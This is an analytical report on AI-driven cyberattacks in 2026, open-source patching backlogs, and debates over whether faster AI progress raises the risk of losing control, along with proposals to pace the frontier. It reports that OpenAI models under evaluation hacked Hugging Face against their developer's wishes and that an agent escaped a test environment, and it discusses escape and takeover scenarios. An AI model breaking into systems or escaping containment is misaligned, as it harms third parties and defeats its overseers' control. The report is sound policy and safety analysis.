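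By May 22 Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 severe flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to fix a severe flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably leaves out the large majority that were still unfixed.

Anthropic expected many more fixes soon because most of its reports were less than 90 days old, but later figures suggest that it was too optimistic. Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list on open-source security, quoted Anthropic's totals for May 22 as 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 fixes. The security company VulnCheck rechecked Anthropic's public ledger in September and counted 202 fixes and 245 withdrawn reports. By then, all the reports in the May total were more than 90 days old. Even if every fix and withdrawal concerned those reports, about 70 percent of the May total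 was still open.

The true number of fixes is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But VulnCheck's percentages imply a total of about 26,000 findings, and fewer than one in ten had reached a maintainer after five months.

Companies that own their code have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Businesses that used Anthropic's public security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Their own staff could change the code without writing a report and waiting for a volunteer to read it. Some open-source projects also keep up. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating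 system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October.

All these fixes still have to reach users. The Record reports that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to install across all their systems.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In Japan, however, reports of data breaches were already climbing. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to a regulator within three to five days of discovering them. The regulator's figures, given in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), show fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, then 830 in the first sixteen days of October, at least seven times the spring's daily rate. The regulator received 2,094 from April to mid-October,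 compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The breaches exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population.

These reports come from the companies affected, so a single break-in can produce many reports. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes an intrusion at the supplier Arcadia that affected nearly 800 organisations, including at least 111 local governments that used its disaster-alert systems. A few such cases could account for much of the jump in October. The regulator's figures also don't show how many attackers used AI, although Nippon.com writes that many are thought to have.

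The harm was clear in individual cases. A ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment, hit the Japanese cloud provider IDC Frontier and cut off services for 495 companies and local governments. One of them, a frozen-food distributor, had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners.

On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers using AI had targeted governments and other critical sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA had dealt with "numerous" automated attacks by then.

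According to the NCSC, attackers were exploiting familiar kinds of weakness. They combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. This let them search for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than a person could, at little cost. AI can find a forgotten access key in minutes, where it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future toolmakers may try harder to hide them.

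If the NCSC is right, keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not have prevented most of these attacks. Project Glasswing dealt with unknown flaws in important software, but the attackers mostly used weaknesses that organisations could have fixed long before. Organisations had left them unfixed without being attacked because few criminals had the time to look for them. AI made searching for flaws easier, which overwhelmed the open-source maintainers and also let criminals find these weaknesses.

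### Why defenders can't simply use the same tools

Defenders have AI too. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. In October, Anthropic began offering its most capable models with fewer restrictions to security professionals who qualify.

But attack is easier to automate than defence, according to the NCSC's Dave Chismon, cited in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked, while a defender often can't tell whether a change has made a system safer. Since AI has improved fastest at work that is easy to check, this difference favours attackers.

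Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker loses almost nothing when an attack fails, while a bad fix can take down a company's network as thoroughly as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, and that defence run by AI agents isn't ready to rely on. Organisations should start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threats for human analysts.

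The FBI recommends containing attacks automatically but requiring human approval for payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). This advice differs from Chismon's less than it seems to, because the NCSC also tells organisations to consider how easily they can reverse an automated action. Someone can reconnect a laptop that software cut off by mistake, but a bank may never recover money sent to a criminal.

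### Months to respond

ARTEX, the tool that most concerned the FBI and the NCSC, gives an idea of how long authorities take to react. Its developers published it as open-source software for testing an organisation's own security. The dates come mostly from ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026):

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warns that AI will transform cyberattack and defence within months |
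| July | ARTEX appears |
| August | Attackers are using ARTEX by this month at the latest |
| October 8 | ARTEX disappears from GitHub, a site where programmers share code |
| November 13 | The FBI issues its first alert about ARTEX |
| December 5 | The FBI warns about this whole class of tools |

Attackers began misusing ARTEX within a few weeks, and the FBI issued an alert about three months later. Its removal from GitHub came too late to contain it. A search of internet records up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages, 90 percent of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to legitimate researchers, so this isn't a count of attackers.

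The general warning came in time, although the alert about ARTEX was late. The Five Eyes gave a timescale of "months" in June, and the rise that the NCSC later described began in September. Organisations also knew what to do, since the recommended measures were mostly old. They ran out of time because three months is too short for thousands of organisations to fix weaknesses they had neglected for years. An earlier FBI alert would have helped some of them, but most of the response time was spent carrying out the measures.

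We can learn much less from the autumn attacks about whether people could lose control of AI itself. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The software did roughly what its users wanted, and the victims could restore their systems, though they couldn't get leaked records back. Good passwords and prompt software updates might do little against an AI system that resisted its own developers.

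An incident in July came closer to that problem. OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI describes it in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* as the most severe activity of this kind by its models so far, and as a failure of alignment as well as security. The models acted against their developer's wishes, but people discovered and investigated the intrusion, so it isn't evidence that AI had permanently escaped human control.

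## Whether faster progress makes loss of control more likely

People lose control of an AI system if it acts against their wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not go that far. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published the same month and since signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI could soon improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The statement asks the US government to help develop ways to slow AI research.

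### The argument from unequal rates

AI capability and the safeguards against it improve at different rates. Safeguards include laws and technical methods, such as monitoring what a model does. If capability improves faster, the gap widens until someone builds a system that nobody knows how to control. Faster AI progress makes that happen sooner unless safeguards also improve faster.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies this argument to Congress, which can take several years to act. He thinks AI could go in that time from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

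Suppose that a law takes three years from first draft to enforcement. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every 24 months, it will be 2.8 times as long by the end of those three years. If it doubles every four months, it will be 512 times as long. At the faster rate, a law first drafted when AI could do two-hour tasks would be enforced only when AI could do tasks that take a person half a working year.

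The danger from an AI system does not double each time its benchmark result does, though. A system that can do two-minute tasks is hardly more dangerous than one that can do one-minute tasks, but a later doubling could increase the danger greatly if it let a system copy itself to other computers unnoticed.

Speed also doesn't widen the gap by itself. Pretend that one number measures capability and another measures safeguards, and that both start at 1:

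| | Capability doubles every | Safeguards double every | Time until capability reaches 512 | Safeguards by then | Capability divided by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 24 months | 36 months | 18 years | 64 | 8 |
| Both six times faster | 4 months | 6 months | 3 years | 64 | 8 |
| Only capability faster | 4 months | 36 months | 3 years | 2 | 256 |

If AI capabilities and safeguards speed up equally, people reach each level of capability sooner but are just as well prepared for it. Faster progress makes loss of control more likely only if capabilities speed up more than safeguards do.

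AI can speed up work on some technical safeguards, as Anthropic's experiment on supervising a stronger model suggests. It seems less likely to speed up lawmaking as much, since laws take time largely because people disagree about them.

### How long laws take

The European Union's AI Act was the first broad law on AI from a major government. Its timetable shows how long such a law can take:

| Stage | Date | Time since the proposal |
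|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – |
| Parliament and member states agree on it | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on some uses of AI apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Original date for most rules on high-risk uses | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
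| Latest date for those rules under a proposed delay | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply with the rules were not ready. If time horizons doubled at METR's long-run rate, they grew about 250-fold between the original proposal in 2021 and the date the rules for general-purpose models took effect. The original proposal contained no such rules because ChatGPT was still a year and a half away, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

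The Act's history illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to regulate, but nobody knows yet what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is difficult and expensive.

Faster progress makes the dilemma worse by leaving less time between when a technology's harms become clear and when it becomes too entrenched to change. Suppose the first happens once the technology has improved eightfold and the second once it has improved 64-fold, which is three doublings later. Legislators have six years to act if each doubling takes 24 months, but only one year if each takes four months.

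Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, which require companies to publish their safety procedures and test results. Stricter rules written in 2023 or 2024 could have missed the most important risks. He now wants mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments start building the capacity to regulate AI before they know exactly which rules they will need, because hiring and training staff takes years.

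Some legislators have moved faster than the EU. California's governor vetoed a bill on the most advanced models in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. That law took effect in January 2026, less than two years after the first bill appeared. In Congress, supporters of the FRONTIER Act introduced a formal bill in July 2026, only seven weeks after the discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, though both chambers still had to pass it.

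International agreements usually take longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force nearly 25 years after Hiroshima. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic, which points out that countries needed decades to build the inspections and trust behind arms-control treaties.

So lawmaking has not become six times faster, even though Britain took 84 years to make boiler inspection compulsory and California took two years to pass a transparency law. The third row of the table describes laws more accurately than the second. Technical safeguards may fall somewhere between the two.

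### Risk per year and risk per step

Even if faster progress leaves people less prepared for each new technology, it may not put them in more danger overall, because it also shortens the time they spend exposed to existing dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these two effects in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Time-based risk builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. The chance of an accidental nuclear war, for example, is higher over a century than over a decade. Step-based risk comes from doing something dangerous for the first time, such as running an AI system capable of escaping. Taking such steps faster doesn't reduce this risk, which Bostrom compares to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

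With invented numbers, suppose that civilisation has to take ten dangerous steps. Each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and other dangers add 0.1 percent a year. If the steps take a century, the total risk is

1 − 0.999^100 × 0.99^10 = 18 percent.

If the same steps take a decade, the total depends on how much more dangerous haste makes them:

| | Years | Risk per year | Risk per step | Total risk |
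|---|---|---|---|---|
| A century of normal progress | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| A decade, with equally careful steps | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| A decade, with less careful steps | 10 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 18% |
| A decade, with careless steps | 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 27% |

In this example, going ten times faster is safer only if it multiplies the risk of each step by less than about 1.9. Speed helps more when the time-based risk is higher. If that risk is 0.3 percent a year, the total risk is 33 percent for the slow century but only 28 percent for the careless decade.

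The benefit of speed also depends on the last step ending the yearly risk, for instance because new technology makes nuclear war far less likely. If the yearly risk continues unchanged, people who finish the steps in ten years still face it for the remaining ninety, so they gain nothing by finishing sooner.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use an economic model to argue that faster progress can make an existential catastrophe less likely. They first consider risk that builds up over time, and assume that the danger at any moment depends on which technologies exist. For example, knowing how to make nuclear weapons increases the danger, and knowing how to make vaccines reduces it.

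The cumulative risk X is the danger at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. The probability of surviving is e^(−X), so if X is 0.4, civilisation has a 67 percent chance of surviving. If technology advances twice as fast at every level, civilisation spends half as long at each one, so X falls to 0.2 and the chance of survival rises to 82 percent.

Faster growth also makes people richer. Extra consumption then matters less to them, and they have a more valuable future to lose, so they are willing to spend more on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly danger can therefore rise at first and then fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets's idea that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains how faster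 growth could be safer overall in an earlier version of the model, even though it made each year more dangerous, because people would reach the safe, rich period sooner and spend fewer years at risk.

The model can also include step-based risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that running dangerous experiments sooner doesn't by itself change the total risk. But if doubling the number of experiments per year more than doubles the yearly danger, faster progress raises the risk from experiments. There is then a safest speed, which is above zero as long as there is any time-based risk.

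In the earlier example, with one step every ten years, each step comes with about 1 percent of time-based risk and 1 percent of its own, or 2 percent in total. Suppose that a step's own risk is proportional to the speed. Doubling the speed then cuts the time-based risk to 0.5 percent per step but raises the step's own risk to 2 percent. Halving the speed does the reverse, so either change raises the total to 2.5 percent, and one step a decade is the safest speed. At one step per year, each step is about 10 percent risky, and the total over all ten steps is about 65 percent.

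According to the abstract of the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, as quoted on Marginal Revolution (2025), the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a good reason not to assume that zero growth is safe, but a weaker reason to speed up AI.

The model speeds up all technology equally, including technology that makes people safer. But AI has sped up attacks on software more than the repair of software, and AI research more than lawmaking. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 version, a commenter raises a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thinks that building an unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than building a safe one, and that it benefits more from extra computing power. If so, speeding up everything equally would still help unsafe projects more.

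The model also depends on fairly sensible policy. In another abstract, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) acknowledge that acceleration could raise total risk if policy failures or the direct dangers of acceleration are extreme enough. Another participant in the same online discussion objects that countries, however rich, often build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. Wealth would not make such countries much more cautious. Similarly, an AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

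The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that spending more on safety would be enough. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the 2020 version assumed that danger comes from consumption, but the most worrying dangers probably come from technology itself. A richer society that consumes less to be safe might still have the technology that threatens it.

A different assumption can reverse the conclusion. One scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that nobody reduces the risks from AI and that the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption. Whether AI is worth building then depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth less than half as much to someone twice as rich, a government that weighs the benefits against the risk should accept very little danger, however fast the economy grows, because even unlimited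 wealth would have limited value. The model assumes that growth makes the world more dangerous, so it can't show that this is true.

For AI, the practical choice is between reaching a dangerous capability now and reaching it a little later. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to help if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. If those other risks total 0.1 percent a year, a two-year delay adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk. If people used those years to reduce the chance of losing control of AI from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, the delay would lower total risk by about 0.3 percentage points.

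This comparison favours a short delay unless the time would be largely wasted or AI is already very safe. But it leaves out some drawbacks of delay. Chips could pile up during a pause and cause a jump in progress when it ends, and a less careful developer could take the lead. People would also wait longer for new medicines, and Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

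### Would slow diffusion give people enough time?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rapid progress inside AI companies would leave everyone else unprepared. In a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that strong limits, often enforced by regulators, already slow the use of AI in highly consequential tasks. They also expect that a badly behaved system would fail in less important jobs, where people would notice, before anyone trusted it with a power grid.

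Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it even when nobody predicted the cause. Governments could protect whistleblowers, strengthen computer networks and require companies to report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to restricting AI to a few companies, because if the world relied on so few, the failure of any one would cause widespread harm.

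The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the cyberattacks it saw in autumn 2026, which supports part of this argument. But many organisations had not built that resilience in time. Resilience also works best against harm that people can recover from, and by definition they could not recover from a permanent loss of control.

Slow diffusion doesn't help if the danger begins inside the company that builds the AI. OpenAI was still evaluating the models that broke into Hugging Face. No hospital or power company had to adopt them first, just as no utility had to adopt nuclear power before governments could use the bomb. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months been training models that could use what was effectively a shared message board, and it noticed only after the intrusion. The response time therefore included months when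 OpenAI didn't know there was a problem.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of its limits will be irrelevant. That forecast depends on the disputed evidence about AI research, but AI could cause harm before its release whether or not that evidence is right.

Resilience still helps in such cases, because well-protected computers are harder for both rogue models and criminals to break into. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where it relies on outsiders having time to notice a problem. The public can't currently see what happens inside AI companies, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents,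 and how they divide their computing power. These figures would give governments some warning before a model is released, if someone independent can check them.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

By September 2026, leaders of the companies racing to develop AI were calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no company should keep scaling up AI at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) days later.

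Amodei gives two reasons for a slowdown. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of AI agents could do when they pursued a goal their developers had not intended. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he gives no probability for this.

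Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Current models are capable enough to study, so another year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time well.

The plan has three parts. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators.

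Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that these proposals all suit Anthropic, which was then ahead of its rivals. Banks accept resident inspectors because governments can punish them if they refuse. An evaluator who works at Anthropic's invitation has no such power and may hope for a well-paid job there. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the misleading accounts of its client Enron. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November and raised $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

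METR's report on Anthropic supports both sides. Without it, outsiders would know much less about the speed-up, but Anthropic decided which evidence they could read.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) partly meets Karpf's objection by proposing federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a major new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and using the evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block any model, including one used only internally, that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

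A speed limit would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve future models. The regulator could extend the wait. Amodei compares this waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

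Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next models from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on better models, as an experiment.

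### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity. Pachocki had suggested this a week earlier in a post described in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

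One advantage of the measure is that it includes gains from better training methods. A cap on computing power would miss these gains, as a METR employee pointed out in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thinks perplexity by itself is a poor basis for a limit. Perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan adds that companies could easily manipulate the figure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

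This is a serious objection, because programming is among the abilities that reinforcement learning improves most, and programming speeds up AI research and cyberattacks. Perplexity would work better as one measure among several than as the main one.

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, and what would happen if one didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. But a limit is supposed to make a company stop before an accident like that happens.

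### What governments have asked for

Governments have mostly called for agreement without saying how fast AI may advance. On November 23, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). That would be very fast for an international agreement, but if AI's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would still grow tenfold before the deadline.

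A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). If the talks drag on, Britain could have neither agreed international principles nor its own AI law.

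The United States and China have taken a smaller step that needs no agreement on limits. Amodei's second essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline can help them notice a danger sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time they need to agree on a response.

### Six weeks that buy two or three days

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be a substantial competitive sacrifice, but it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the median delay to dangerous capabilities in the AI Futures Project's model is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

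The effect is so small because Anthropic is postponing one stage of training while its research continues. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, six weeks of research lets a company do about 13 percent more effective training on the same chips. The model starts training later but needs less time to reach a given level of capability.

Waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies applied them to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate their effect on the arrival of superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's:

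| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | – |

*Lifland gives one range for waits of 60 to 90 days, and the table assigns its lower end to 60 days and its upper end to 90.*

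During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one does. In a 60-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so the company loses 20 days. These losses add up over several generations of models.

Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other, and the range of plausible delays is wide. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of about three for a 60-day wait to add even one year, the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reaches a similar conclusion without a detailed model. He assumes that AI needs six more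 generations to become extremely dangerous. Even if all research stopped for 14 days after each one, the total delay would be only 84 days.

Lifland thinks several years are necessary, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group suggests starting with a mandatory pause, during which companies might have to use all their computing power to run existing models.

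A delay of several years would be longer than America's lead over China, so Lifland thinks the two countries would probably need an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose one that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Each country would need to verify that the other was complying. Anthropic, quoted by Goldstein, warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continues while others stop could take the lead.

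Amodei rejects a full pause as impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with China. If China refused to slow down, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.
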